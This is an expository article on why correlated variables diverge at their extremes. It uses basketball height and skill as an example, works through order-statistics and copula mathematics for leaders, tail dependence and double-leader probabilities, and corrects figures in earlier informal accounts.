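# The tails come apart: why correlated variables diverge at their extremes

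## What diverges, and the basic reason

Two measures are correlated when high values of one tend to go with high values of the other. Height and weight are correlated, and so are test scores and later earnings. Yet the case that ranks first on one measure seldom ranks first on the other. The tallest man in a country is probably not the heaviest, and the pupil with the best marks will probably not end up the richest. People often call this pattern "the tails come apart". The tails are the ends of a distribution, where the rare values lie. The pattern matters to anyone who picks by one measure hoping to get the best on another, as employers and charitable donors often do.

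Height and skill at basketball are a convenient example. The average player in the NBA, the top North American league, stood 78.54 inches (about 6'7") at the start of the 2024–25 season, according to Sports Illustrated's *What's the Average Height of an NBA Player in 2025?*. The average American man stands 68.9 inches, and nine men in ten fall between 63.9 and 73.7 inches, as Fryar, Gu and colleagues found in *Anthropometric Reference Data for Children and Adults* (2025). Those figures imply a standard deviation (SD) of about 3 inches. The SD is the usual unit for distance from the average. On a bell curve, about two thirds of cases lie within one SD of the average and about 95 per cent within two. The average NBA player is therefore about 3.2 SDs taller than the average American man, a height that roughly one man in 1,500 reaches, so height plainly has a lot to do with who plays at this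 level.

The tallest player is not necessarily the best. The tallest NBA player in the 2026–27 season is Tacko Fall, at 7'6". The Philadelphia 76ers signed him to a two-way contract, which splits his time between the NBA team and its minor-league affiliate (Sports Illustrated, *The NBA's Tallest Players of the 2026–27 Season*, 2026). In his 37 earlier NBA games, he averaged 2.2 points and 6.2 minutes (KTOP-AM, *76ers bring in 7-foot-6 Tacko Fall, 2 others*, 2026). Olivier Rioux, a college player, is taller still, at 7'9". He was a reserve in Florida and made his first start only in November 2026, after moving to UC Irvine (Grieco, *From Gator to Anteater*, 2026).

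The league also has a near-exception in Victor Wembanyama of the San Antonio Spurs, who is 7'4". CBS Sports' *Ranking the NBA's top 100 players* (2026) put him first before the season began. By the end of November he was averaging 30.4 points a game and led the Most Valuable Player ballot in The Ringer's *NBA First-Quarter Awards* (2026). A year earlier, before Fall's return, he was the tallest man in the league, and Sports Illustrated's *Tallest NBA Players of 2025–26 (and All Time)* said he had a real argument as the best player in the world. Ziller's *It's Victor Wembanyama vs. Time (Among Others) for the NBA MVP* (2026) recounts that voters put him third that season, behind Shai Gilgeous-Alexander and Nikola Jokic. Neither of them is on the current list of players over seven feet. So one man can be extreme in both height and skill, but his ranks in the two still tend to differ slightly.

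### The ellipse

The pattern is visible in a scatterplot where each dot is a person, with height (X) on the horizontal axis and skill (Y) on the vertical axis, both in SDs from the average. The correlation, ρ, measures how closely the dots follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Its square, R², is the share of the variance in Y explained by a straight-line prediction from X. If both measures follow bell curves and ρ is zero, the cloud of dots is round. As ρ rises, the cloud narrows into an ellipse tilted up to the right, and at ρ = 1 it becomes a line.

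The best-known informal account of the pattern, Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from this picture. Lewis notes that an ellipse is rounded rather than pointed at its upper right, so the dot furthest to the right sits below the top of the cloud, and the highest dot sits some way to the left of the right edge.

The geometry is exact for a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Its contours of equal density satisfy

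x² − 2ρxy + y² = c²(1 − ρ²),

where c sets the size of the contour. The point furthest right is (c, ρc) and the highest point is (ρc, c). Take ρ = 0.5 and c = 4. The contour reaches +4 SD on X at a place where Y is only +2, and it reaches +4 on Y where X is only +2. At the tip of the long axis, where a case is equally extreme on both, each value is about +3.5. A case at +4 on both lies outside the contour altogether. (The contour is not a wall. Dots do fall beyond it, but they become rarer the further out one goes.)

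The scatterplots in *Why the tails come apart* came from an image search, so they illustrate the claim but do not test it. One plots a baseball's speed as it leaves the pitcher's hand against its speed as it crosses the plate. These are nearly the same quantity, and Lewis guessed that R² was above 0.8, but the fastest ball at the hand is not the fastest at the plate.

### Counting the people behind the leader

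The divergence that the ellipse describes occurs because a correlation below 1 allows for other influences on Y, and a case that is extreme on X is not especially likely to be extreme on those. Basketball ability, for example, depends on strength, agility and coordination as well as height.

Lewis made this concrete with a toy model in which wealth depends on two things only, intelligence and conscientiousness. The two count equally, both follow bell curves, and they are independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Wealth is simply their sum. Now suppose a population with about 10 people at +4 SD in intelligence and about 500 at +3 SD. (The 500 is a generous rounding, since a bell curve puts about 43 times as many people above +3 as above +4.)

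The 10 most intelligent people should be average in conscientiousness, because the two traits are independent. Their two scores typically add up to 4 + 0 = 4. About one person in 44 is above +2 SD on a bell curve, so the expected number of these 10 people above +2 SD in conscientiousness is about 0.2, and most likely none of them are.

The 500 people at +3 are also average in conscientiousness as a group, so their typical total is only 3. But there are 50 times as many of them as there are people at +4, and about 80 should be above +1 in conscientiousness. That gives each of those 80 a total above 4, which makes them richer than the typical person at +4. About 11 of them should even be above +2 in conscientiousness, for a total above 5.

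The table extends the same count to lower levels of the scale. It assumes that everyone in a group is exactly at that group's level, and gives the highest conscientiousness to expect in a group of that size.

| Intelligence (SD) | People | Average total | Highest conscientiousness to expect (SD) | Highest total to expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | 10 | 4 | +1.5 | 5.5 |
| +3 | 500 | 3 | +3.0 | 6.0 |
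| +2 | 7,000 | 2 | +3.8 | 5.8 |
| +1 | 50,000 | 1 | +4.2 | 5.2 |

Moving down a level lowers everyone's intelligence by one unit, but the larger group improves the best draw on the other factor. From +4 to +3, the improvement outweighs the lost unit, because the best of 500 draws is much higher than the best of 10. Below +3, the best draw improves more and more slowly and no longer makes up for the lost unit. The richest person in this population will therefore probably be very intelligent, around +3, but not the most intelligent. The people at +4 are still the richest group on average (third column), so anyone who had to bet on a person knowing only their intelligence should bet on one of them.

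Lewis wrote the post partly to argue against another explanation, that more is not always better. A very tall player might lose agility, a tennis player with an enormous serve might neglect the rest of the game, and a very high IQ might bring a greater risk of mental illness. Lewis thought such hidden drawbacks were probably common but found it implausible that they explained every instance of so widespread a pattern. The tails still diverge in the toy model, which has no such drawbacks. In that model, an extra unit of intelligence adds the same amount to wealth at every level, and the most intelligent people are no less conscientious than anyone else.

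This is the most useful point in the post, and it is easy to take too far. The fact that the tallest player is not the best is not evidence either way about whether too much height does harm. A 7'6" player seems quite likely to lose some agility or stamina, but finding out whether extra height eventually makes players worse takes more than knowing who is tallest and who is best.

### Ranks, expected scores and correlations

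The phrase "the tails come apart" covers three different claims, which have different conditions and can hold separately.

In a large sample, the person who ranks first on X rarely ranks first on Y. With only two people and ρ = 0.5, whoever is higher on X is also higher on Y two times in three. As the sample grows, more people score almost as high on X as the leader, and any of them may score higher on Y because of the other factors that affect it. The same person is then unlikely to lead on both. Lewis noted that the stronger the correlation, the larger the sample has to be before this happens. In one of the post's scatterplots, of the Old Faithful geyser, a single point is highest on both measures, though Lewis suspected that it was an outlier.

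Another claim is that the leader's expected Y is less extreme than their X. This is regression to the mean, and sample size has nothing to do with it. For a bivariate normal distribution with both measures in SDs, the expected value of Y for a case at X = x is

E[Y | X = x] = ρx.

With ρ = 0.5, someone 4 standard deviations above the mean on X has an expected Y of +2, and someone at +1 has an expected Y of +0.5. The proportion is the same everywhere, but the absolute gap, (1 − ρ)x, grows with x, which is why people notice it at the extremes. The formula also works in the other direction, so a case at +4 on Y has an expected X of +2. Because the relationship is symmetrical, it can't be explained by a force that pulls exceptional people back towards the average. The claim about expected scores can hold even when the claim about ranks does not. In a team of three players, for example, the tallest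 may well be the best and still be much less remarkable for skill than for height.

The correlation also looks weaker inside a top slice. If a researcher studies only the tallest one per cent of men, height varies very little, while strength, agility and the rest vary as much as before, so the dots in the slice look like a shapeless cloud. An extra inch may still have the same effect. The psychologist Robert Abelson, quoted on an American Mathematical Society blog, writes that cutting off the tails of X lowers its correlation with other variables but does not systematically alter the slope of the line that predicts them. A narrow slice from the middle of the height range would also show a weak correlation.

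### Correcting a figure in Lewis's post

Lewis offers a second geometrical picture, in which each measure is an arrow and predicting one measure from the other means multiplying by the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The picture is sound, but the post equates the cosine with R², when the formula E[Y | X = x] = ρx shows that it equals ρ. The post therefore pairs an R² of 0.5 with an angle of 60 degrees and an expected fall from +4 SD to +2 SD, but those figures belong to ρ = 0.5, for which R² is 0.25. When R² is 0.5, ρ is √0.5, or about 0.71, the angle is 45 degrees, and a case at +4 SD on X has an expected Y of about +2.8 SD. The difference is considerable, because about one case in 44 lies above +2 SD on a bell curve and only about one in 400 lies above +2.8 SD.

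The toy model supports the corrected figure. Intelligence and conscientiousness contribute equally to wealth in the model, so intelligence explains half the variance (R² = 0.5). A person at +4 in intelligence has an expected total of 4. The variances of independent factors add, so the SD of the total is √2, or about 1.41. The person's expected wealth is therefore 4/1.41, or about 2.8 SDs above the mean.

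(The post is also a little off about height. It places 6'7" within a couple of SDs of the median American man, where the survey by Fryar and colleagues implies more than three. Its point survives, since one man in 1,500 still leaves tens of thousands of American men who are taller than the average NBA player and do not play in the NBA.)

A multiplier of one half is correct in different units, which may be how the confusion arises. Neyman (2023), in *How Much Do You Believe Your Results?*, considers a trial of some intervention whose measured performance S is the sum of its true quality V and a random error E, each with an SD of 1. Someone who knows V and wants to guess S should guess S = V. Someone in the more usual position, who knows S and wants to guess V, needs a different line through the ellipse, one that has as much of the ellipse on one side as on the other at every value of S. That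 line is

E[V | S] = 0.5 × S.

When measured performance is 4, the expected true quality is therefore 2. Since S has an SD of 1.41, the measured performance is 2.8 SDs above average, while the expected quality is only 2 SDs above. The ratio of 2 to 2.8 is 0.71, which is ρ. The multiplier from score to expected quality is ρ when both are measured in SDs. In raw units it is R², provided the score is the sum of true value and independent error.

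## How far the leader on one measure falls on the other

The formula E[Y | X = x] = ρx gives the expected Y for a case whose X is known. The leader's X depends on the size of the group, since the best of a thousand applicants usually scores higher on X than the best of ten. The correlation and the group size together therefore determine the leader's expected Y and how often the same case comes first on both measures.

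With both measures in SDs and a bivariate normal distribution, one equation describes every case:

Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z.

Z stands for everything that affects Y and is independent of X. It follows a bell curve with an SD of 1. The two weights give Y a variance of ρ² + (1 − ρ²) = 1. At ρ = 0.5, Y = 0.5X + 0.87Z, so the other influences together have more weight than X. Even at ρ = 0.9, the weight on Z is 0.44, nearly half the weight on X.

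### The leader's expected score

Sorting n cases by X, from the lowest value, X(1), to the highest, X(n), gives the order statistics of X. Each order statistic has a concomitant, which is the Y value of the same case, and the concomitants are written Y[1] to Y[n]. If 1,000 pupils sit an exam, X(1000) is the top mark and Y[1000] is the later income of the pupil who got it. The highest income in the group is Y(1000), with round brackets, and it probably belongs to a different pupil.

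Sorting the cases by X reveals nothing about Z, so the leader's Z is zero on average, like anyone's. The leader's expected Y is therefore

E[Y[n]] = ρ × E[X(n)].

The expected maximum of n draws from a bell curve has no simple formula, but a computer can calculate it to any accuracy. Gwern's web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares a dozen ways to do this and includes a lookup table for groups of up to 200. The table below covers a wider range of group sizes and applies the formula at two correlations.

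| Cases (n) | Expected highest X (SD) | Leader's expected Y at ρ = 0.5 | Leader's expected Y at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 2.92 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 4.38 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 6.45 | 3.22 | 5.80 |

The maximum grows slowly with the group's size, n. On average it is at most √(2 ln n) SDs above the mean, and making the group a thousand times larger raises it by only about 1.6 SDs.

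Y follows the same bell curve as X, so the highest Y in a group of 1,000 also has an expected value of 3.24. On Y, the leader on X falls short of the leader on Y by an average of (1 − ρ) × 3.24, which is 1.62 SDs at ρ = 0.5 and 0.32 at ρ = 0.9. Individual results vary widely. At ρ = 0.5, the Y value of the leader on X has an SD of about 0.88, and about one such leader in 30 is below the population average on Y.

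If the average Y rises with X, nobody in the group has a higher expected Y than the leader on X, even when the variables are not normally distributed. Khaledi and Kochar (2000) proved in *Stochastic Comparisons and Dependence among Concomitants of Order Statistics* that, under this condition, expected Y rises with rank on X. They also proved a stronger ordering under a stricter condition, which a bivariate normal distribution with positive ρ meets. The stronger ordering implies that the leader on X is more likely than anyone else to lead on Y, though that chance may be small.

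### Little separates the top few

At every rank on X, the expected Y is ρ times the expected X. In a group of 1,000, second place on X has an expected value of about 2.95, which is 0.29 SD behind the leader, and tenth place about 2.34. At ρ = 0.5, the runner-up's expected Y is only about 0.15 SD below the leader's. The Z part of each person's score has an SD of 0.87, so the difference between two people's Z parts has an SD of 1.22, about eight times the expected gap. The leader on X scores higher than the runner-up on Y only about 55 times in 100, compared with 67 for the higher scorer on X in a random pair. The tenth-placed person on X, nearly a whole SD behind the leader, scores higher than the leader on Y about 36 times in 100.

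In larger groups, the order of the top scorers on X matters even less for their scores on Y. Khaledi and Kochar credit the large-sample theory for bivariate normal data to H. A. David and Janos Galambos, who published it in 1974. It describes a fixed number of top scorers on X, say the top five, as the group size n grows without limit. If we subtract ρ√(2 log n) from each scorer's Y, the five results behave more and more like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1 − ρ².

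This happens because the top scores on X get closer together as the group grows. The expected gap between first and second place shrinks from 0.29 SD in a group of a thousand to about 0.20 in a group of a million, and continues towards zero. Once the top five are nearly level on X, ρX adds nearly the same amount to each person's Y, so their differences on Y come almost entirely from the Z terms, which are independent of one another and of X.

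In the limit, the order of the top five on X gives no information about their order on Y, and each has a one-in-five chance of being the best of the five on Y. A selector choosing between the top two names on a long list of test scores therefore learns almost nothing from the difference in their scores, unless the correlation is very high. At ρ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the leader beats the runner-up on Y about 65 times in 100. That is better than 55, but well below the 86 times in 100 that the higher scorer on X wins on Y in a random pair.

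X still matters at the top. The test is good at separating the top few from everyone else, even though it does badly at telling them apart. All five people share the term ρ√(2 log n) because they are at the top. At ρ = 0.5 in a group of 1,000, both the leader and the runner-up can expect a Y about 1.5 SDs or more above the average, compared with zero for a person drawn at random.

Khorrami Chokami and Kratz (2023), in *On the Relation Between Extremal Dependence and Concomitants*, present a later form of the result, which gives the distribution of the best Y among the top k on X. In the limit, this is the distribution of the highest of k independent draws. Nagaraja and David (1994) had earlier studied the same quantity in *Distribution of the Maximum of Concomitants of Selected Order Statistics*. It is useful to anyone who draws up a shortlist by X and then picks the best on Y.

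The limit gives poor estimates for real groups because √(2 log n) approaches the expected maximum so slowly. For n = 1,000, it is 3.72, while the expected maximum is 3.24. For n = 1,000,000, the values are 5.26 and 4.86. Multiplying ρ by the exact expected maximum, as in the table above, gives the leader's expected Y in a real group.

### The leader's place on the other measure

An expected Y of 1.62 SDs is high, but in a group of 1,000 many people score higher. We can count them by comparing the leader on X with one other member of the group.

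Taking one person out of 1,000 hardly changes the others, so the rival's Y has an average of about 0 and a variance of about 1. The leader, at X = 3.24, has an average Y of 0.5 × 3.24 = 1.62 and a variance of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The rival's Y minus the leader's Y therefore has an average of −1.62 and a variance of 1.75, which is an SD of 1.32. The rival wins when this difference is above zero, which is 1.62/1.32 = 1.22 SDs above the average difference. About 11 per cent of a bell curve lies beyond that point, so about 110 of the 999 rivals beat the leader on Y.

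In general, if m is the leader's X and Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z, the expected number of people ahead is about

(n − 1) × Φ(−ρm/√(2 − ρ²)).

At ρ = 0.9 the average difference is −2.92 and the SD is 1.09. Zero is then 2.67 SDs away, the chance for each rival is about 0.4 per cent, and about 4 people beat the leader, who finishes fifth on average. (A fuller calculation lets the leader's X vary from one group to another and keeps every rival's X below it. It gives 112 people at ρ = 0.5 and 4.2 at ρ = 0.9, so the shortcut does well.)

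The distribution is lopsided. At ρ = 0.5, half of all leaders on X have no more than about 55 people ahead of them on Y. The average is twice that because a few leaders do badly, and the one in 30 who is below average on Y has roughly 500 people or more ahead. First place on Y is still the most likely single place for the leader on X at both correlations, though there are 999 other possible places.

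In *Distribution and Expected Value of the Rank of a Concomitant of an Order Statistic*, David, O'Connell and Yang (1977) worked out the exact theory of this rank for samples of any size, with a table of its probabilities for bivariate normal data and a longer table of expected ranks. They found that the formulas for very large samples need only small corrections even when n is modest, which is why the rough calculation above comes so close. In *General Distribution Theory of the Concomitants of Order Statistics*, Yang (1977) extended the theory to other distributions and used it to make predictions about a round-robin tournament.

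The same formula applies to people at any fixed percentile of X. Someone at the 99th percentile is 2.33 SDs above average. At ρ = 0.5, they can expect to outscore Φ(0.5 × 2.33/1.32) = Φ(0.88), or 81 per cent, of the population on Y. At ρ = 0.9, they can expect to outscore 97 per cent. These percentages are the same whether the group has ten thousand members or ten million.

The leader's percentile on Y, by contrast, rises as the group grows. At ρ = 0.5, about 11 per cent of a group of a thousand beat the leader on Y, compared with about 3.4 per cent of a group of a million. The number of people who beat the leader also grows, from about 110 to about 34,000.

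### The chance of leading on both

For a group of two there is an exact formula with a geometrical proof. Subtract the second person's scores from the first person's. One of them leads on both measures when the two differences have the same sign. The differences also follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ, so they form a tilted ellipse. Stretching the plane turns the ellipse into a circle, and the quarter of the plane where both differences are positive becomes a wedge with an angle of 90° plus arcsin ρ. A circular cloud puts dots in a wedge in proportion to its angle. The region where both differences are negative is a second wedge of the same size, so the chance of a double leader is

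p₂ = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

At ρ = 0.5 the arcsine is 30°, so each wedge spans 120° and the two together cover two thirds of the circle, which gives the two-in-three chance mentioned earlier. At ρ = 0.9 the chance is 86 per cent.

Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, give a formula for a group of any size. Their subject was the weather, and in particular whether a single storm is responsible for the record rainfall at two different stations. Let F(x, y) be the chance that a random case is below x on one measure and below y on the other. If a given case has scores X and Y, it leads on both when each of the other n − 1 cases is below it on both, and the chance of that is F(X, Y) multiplied by itself n − 1 times. Any of the n cases could be the double leader, so

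pₙ = n × E[F(X, Y)ⁿ⁻¹].

When X and Y are independent, this probability is 1/n, the chance that two separate lotteries pick the same winner. Dombry and colleagues also point out that rescaling the measures does not change the probability if the cases stay in the same order, so a researcher can record wealth in dollars or on a logarithmic scale and get the same result.

The correlation between two measures must be surprisingly high before the same case is likely to lead on both. Gwern simulated normal samples to find the correlation at which the chance is 50 per cent. It was about 0.43 for three cases, 0.78 for ten, 0.91 for a hundred and 0.92 for 193. Few measures in social science correlate at 0.9 with anything other than another version of the same measure.

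### How fast the chance falls

The approximate rate for large groups follows from a count. The leader on either measure is near a level that a single case reaches with probability of about 1/n. If the measures were independent, a case would reach that level on both with probability 1/n². A positive correlation raises this to roughly n to the power −2/(1 + ρ), an exponent that comes from the shape of the joint tail. Multiplying by the n cases that might do it gives

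pₙ ≈ n^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ)),

apart from a factor that changes slowly with n. Van der Hofstad and Honnappa (2019), in *Large Deviations of Bivariate Gaussian Extrema*, proved a version of this count on a logarithmic scale, for levels above the one that leaders usually reach. As the level comes down to the leaders' own, their exponent becomes −(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). Gnedin (1998), in *Records from a multivariate normal sample*, studied a closely related problem, the chance that the latest of n cases sets a record on every measure at once. That chance is pₙ/n, since each of the n cases is equally likely to be the double leader.

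The exponent is −1 when the measures are independent, −0.6 at ρ = 0.25, −1/3 at ρ = 0.5 and about −0.05 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 0.5, going from a thousand cases to a million divides the chance that the same case leads on both measures by 10 (the cube root of 1,000), compared with 1,000 when the measures are independent.

The slowly changing factor, log n to the power −ρ/(1 + ρ), has some effect in practice. When ρ = 0.5, numerical integration gives a chance of about 4.4 per cent for a thousand cases and 0.36 per cent for a million, a twelvefold drop. When ρ = 0.9, the chance falls from about 37 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the slowly changing factor accounts for nearly half of that decline.

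The chance of a double leader, pₙ, tends to zero much more slowly than 1/n, but many informal accounts get this rate wrong. Gwern writes that the chance approaches 1/n, with the correlation acting as a constant boost that fades as the group grows. The blog post *Why the tails (sometimes) don't come apart* repeats the claim and concludes that in the limit a double leader appears "no faster than chance". Both rely on a true theorem, which Gwern traces to a 1960 paper by Sibuya. In a bivariate normal sample with ρ below 1, the highest X and the highest Y become independent as n grows. Dombry and colleagues show that pₙ tends to zero exactly when the maxima become independent in this way, but the theorem doesn't establish how fast pₙ falls.

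A positive correlation raises the probability of a double leader by a larger factor in a larger group, even though double leaders become rarer. By the formula above, the ratio of pₙ to 1/n grows roughly as n to the power 2ρ/(1 + ρ), without limit for any positive ρ. At ρ = 0.5, a double leader is about 44 times as likely as it would be by chance in a group of a thousand, and about 3,600 times as likely in a group of a million.

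Gwern's own simulations show the ratio growing with group size. At ρ = 0.25 the probability of a double leader is 0.580 for two cases, 0.295 for five, 0.179 for ten and 0.111 for twenty, or 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.2 times the chance level of 1/n. The idea of a constant boost may come from a formula on the same page for the Ali–Mikhail–Haq copula, which Gwern uses as a stand-in for the normal distribution. With the copula, the advantage over chance does level off. In its limiting case the probability is 2/(n + 1), or about twice the chance level in any large group. The copula matches the normal closely for two or three cases, but its probabilities then fall too fast, reaching 0.077 for twenty cases where the normal gives 0.111.

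The error matters most at high correlations. Gwern describes it as nearly impossible for the same case to lead a million others on both measures even at ρ = 0.95, which is about the correlation between two sittings of the SAT, the American college admissions test. Numerical integration shows that if a million people sat such a test twice, the chance of the same person coming top both times would be about 35 per cent.

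Gwern's conclusion still holds after the correction. Even a correlation of 0.9999 produces different leaders on X and Y once the sample is large enough, so finding different leaders doesn't show that X is unimportant to Y. The chance that the same person leads on both is also a poor way to judge a test. It counts picking the second-best person out of a million as a failure, and it makes a good test look worse because more people took it.

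### Why a larger group still gives a better leader

The table puts the results for the two group sizes together.

| Correlation | Cases | Leader's expected Y (SD) | People ahead on Y, on average | Chance of leading on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.62 | 110 | 4.4% |
| 0.5 | 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 34,000 | 0.36% |
| 0.9 | 1,000 | 2.92 | 4 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 1,000,000 | 4.38 | 40 | 20% |

At both correlations, the leader on X in a larger group is less likely to be first on Y but has a higher expected Y. A larger group raises the leader's X, and the leader's expected Y rises by ρ times that increase. But a larger group also includes more people who might have an exceptional Z, so the best Y in the group rises by more than the leader's does. At ρ = 0.5, the leader's expected shortfall behind the best Y grows from 1.62 SDs to 2.43.

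Take an employer who hires the top scorer on a test that correlates at 0.5 with performance on the job. With a thousand applicants, the expected performance of the person hired is a level that about one applicant in 19 exceeds. With a million applicants it is a level that only about one in 130 exceeds, so the employer gains from the larger pool. Yet the chance of having hired the best performer among the applicants has fallen from one in 23 to about one in 280. (The arithmetic is the same for best-of-n sampling, in which a developer draws n outputs from an AI model and keeps the one with the highest score, provided that scores and true quality follow a bivariate normal distribution.)

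The leader's expected Y can stop rising or fall only if the average Y at a given X levels off or falls at high values of X. A correlation below 1 cannot cause this by itself, however large the group.

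## Whether joint extremes persist: tail dependence and copulas

In a bivariate normal distribution, the correlation ρ determines how often the extremes of X and Y coincide, but this is not true of other distributions. Two share prices can have the same correlation as two exam marks, yet crash together far more often than one pupil comes near the top in both exams. To explain the difference, we need to separate how the two variables are related from the shape of each variable's own distribution.

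### From values to ranks

Suppose we replace each person's X with U, the share of the population below them on X, and their Y with V, the share below them on Y. Someone at the 99th percentile for height and the 70th for skill becomes the point (0.99, 0.70). U and V are each spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the distributions of X and Y, so a scatterplot of them shows only how the ranks are related. The joint distribution of U and V is called the copula of X and Y, written C(u, v), and it gives the chance that a randomly chosen person has U ≤ u and V ≤ v.

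The mathematician Abe Sklar proved in 1959 that every joint distribution splits in this way. If F(x) is the share of the population below x on X, and G(y) the share below y on Y, the chance that a case is below x on X and below y on Y is C(F(x), G(y)). An analyst can therefore change the curves of the individual variables and keep the copula, or change the copula and keep the curves. Rescaling a variable can change its correlation with another but does not change the copula.

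The tail-dependence coefficient, λ, comes from the copula's upper corner:

λ = lim P(V > u | U > u) as u approaches 1.

At u = 0.99, the probability in this formula is the chance that someone in the top 1 per cent on X is also in the top 1 per cent on Y. If λ is 0.25, about one in four of the most extreme cases on X is equally extreme on Y. If λ is zero, that share falls toward zero as the threshold rises, and statisticians call the variables asymptotically independent. The lower tail has a matching coefficient.

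### The same correlation with different tails

The table shows, for three distributions, the chance that a case in a given top group on X is in the same top group on Y. In all three, the higher scorer on X in a random pair is also higher on Y two times in three. One is the bivariate normal with ρ = 0.5. Another is the bivariate Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, which also has a correlation of 0.5 but has heavier tails. The third uses a Gumbel copula, a formula often used to study extremes, with its parameter θ set to 1.5.

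| Top group | Independent | Normal | Student t | Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 34% | 44% |
| 1% | 1% | 13% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 26% | 41% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.45% | 25% | 41% |
| Limit (λ) | 0 | 0 | 25% | 41% |

The normal and the Student t look fairly similar in the top 5 per cent, but at the one-in-a-million level a joint extreme is more than 50 times as likely under the Student t.

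### Why joint extremes vanish in the normal distribution

The statistician Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that λ is zero for a bivariate normal distribution at any ρ below 1. As de Carvalho and Ramos explain in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II* (2012), the independence of the highest X and the highest Y in large samples is equivalent to λ = 0. (When λ is positive, the chance of a double leader levels off above zero.)

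The reason is the growing gap of (1 − ρ)x between a case's X and its expected Y. To reach x on Y as well, the case must fill the gap from its other influences, whose SD stays at √(1 − ρ²). The good fortune required, measured in SDs, is therefore

x √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)).

At ρ = 0.5, a case at threshold x on X reaches the same threshold on Y only if the other influences on Y are at least 0.58x SDs above their mean. That is 1.3 SDs at the threshold for the top 1 per cent, 1.8 for the top 0.1 per cent and 2.7 for the top one in a million. Cases well beyond the threshold on X need less, but they are too rare to change the result.

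The probability approaches its limit slowly, and more slowly at high correlations. At ρ = 0.9, 44 per cent of the cases in the top 0.1 per cent on X are also in the top 0.1 per cent on Y, compared with 26 per cent for the Student t at ρ = 0.5, even though λ is zero for the first and positive for the second. De Carvalho and Ramos warn that λ is zero in many cases where dependence persists at quite high levels. For a selector who works with the top 1 per cent, the probability at that threshold is what matters, and λ can be a poor guide to it.

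Even when λ is zero, cases that are extreme on X can still score high on Y. The coefficient uses equally rare thresholds for both variables, and Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2025) point out in *Asymptotic independence in more than two dimensions* that lowering the threshold for one variable changes the result. In normal data with a positive ρ, about half of the cases more than t SDs above the mean on X are also more than ρt SDs above the mean on Y, for any very high t. The share that are also more than t SDs above the mean on Y approaches zero as t increases.

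### How fast they vanish

Since λ is zero for every normal distribution short of ρ = 1, it cannot distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from one of 0.9. In 1996 Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn introduced a second coefficient, η, to measure the speed of the decline. Let t be the share of cases above a threshold on each variable, so that t is 0.01 for the top 1 per cent. The chance that a case is above both thresholds then behaves like

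t^(1/η),

apart from a factor that changes slowly with t. Independent variables have η = 1/2, which gives t². At η = 1, joint extremes thin out at about the same rate as single ones, and λ can be positive. Between these values, joint extremes become rare faster than single extremes but more slowly than chance alone would make them.

For the normal distribution, η = (1 + ρ)/2. *Bivariate tail estimation* (Draisma, Drees and colleagues, 2004) also gives the slowly changing factor. De Carvalho and Ramos describe a rescaled version, 2η − 1, which runs from −1 to 1 like a correlation. For normal data it equals ρ, so on this scale the correlation does not weaken in the tail.

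At ρ = 0.5, η is 0.75, so the joint probability behaves like t^(4/3) and the conditional probability in the table like t^(1/3). The chance that the same member of a group ranks first on both variables falls at this same rate as the group grows.

Relative to chance, however, joint extremes, like double leaders, become more common as the cutoff rises. In the table's normal column, they are 5 times as frequent as under independence in the top 5 per cent, 13 times in the top 1 per cent and 54 times in the top 0.1 per cent. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026) describes the same pattern in a Gaussian copula (the copula of a normal distribution) fitted to basketball players' points, rebounds and assists. With assists held at a fixed level, joint high scores in points and rebounds become more frequent relative to independence as the threshold rises. This increase in relative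 frequency can occur even when λ = 0, so it does not show that extremes persist.

### A shared scale or a shared shock

A computer can produce a pair of Student t values, X and Y, by drawing two correlated normal values and multiplying both by the same random factor, W. *The t Copula and Related Copulas* (Demarta and McNeil, 2005) starts from this construction. W is usually close to 1 but is occasionally much larger, which moves both values away from the centre. An extreme X usually means that W was large, in which case Y was multiplied by the same large factor.

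The shared factor stops the required good fortune from growing. In the Student t, the spread of Y around its expected value increases with X, so the gap of (1 − ρ)x and the spread that might fill it grow together. The good fortune needed settles at √((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)), where ν is the number of degrees of freedom. This expression appears in the formula for λ, which *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) gives as

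λ = 2T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))).

T(z) is the share of a Student t distribution with ν + 1 degrees of freedom that lies below z. With ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, λ is about 0.25. Even at ρ = 0 it is about 0.08, so about one in 13 of the most extreme cases on X is equally extreme on Y although the two are uncorrelated. This happens because the size of X helps predict W, and so the likely size of Y, even when knowing whether X is high or low doesn't help predict whether Y is high or low. As ν rises, W varies less, the distribution approaches the normal and λ falls towards zero.

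The Gumbel copula reaches a positive λ by a different formula. On its diagonal, where both variables have the same percentile, C(u, u) equals u to the power 2^(1/θ). The chance that both exceed u is 1 − 2u + C(u, u). For a small top share t = 1 − u, this is approximately (2 − 2^(1/θ))t, and dividing by t gives

λ = 2 − 2^(1/θ).

In the Gumbel copula, the variables are independent at θ = 1 and the tail-dependence coefficient λ is zero. λ is 0.41 at θ = 1.5 and approaches 1 as θ grows. The Gumbel copula has tail dependence only in the upper tail, whereas the Student t copula has it equally in both. This difference matters for share prices because investors may react differently to bad and good news.

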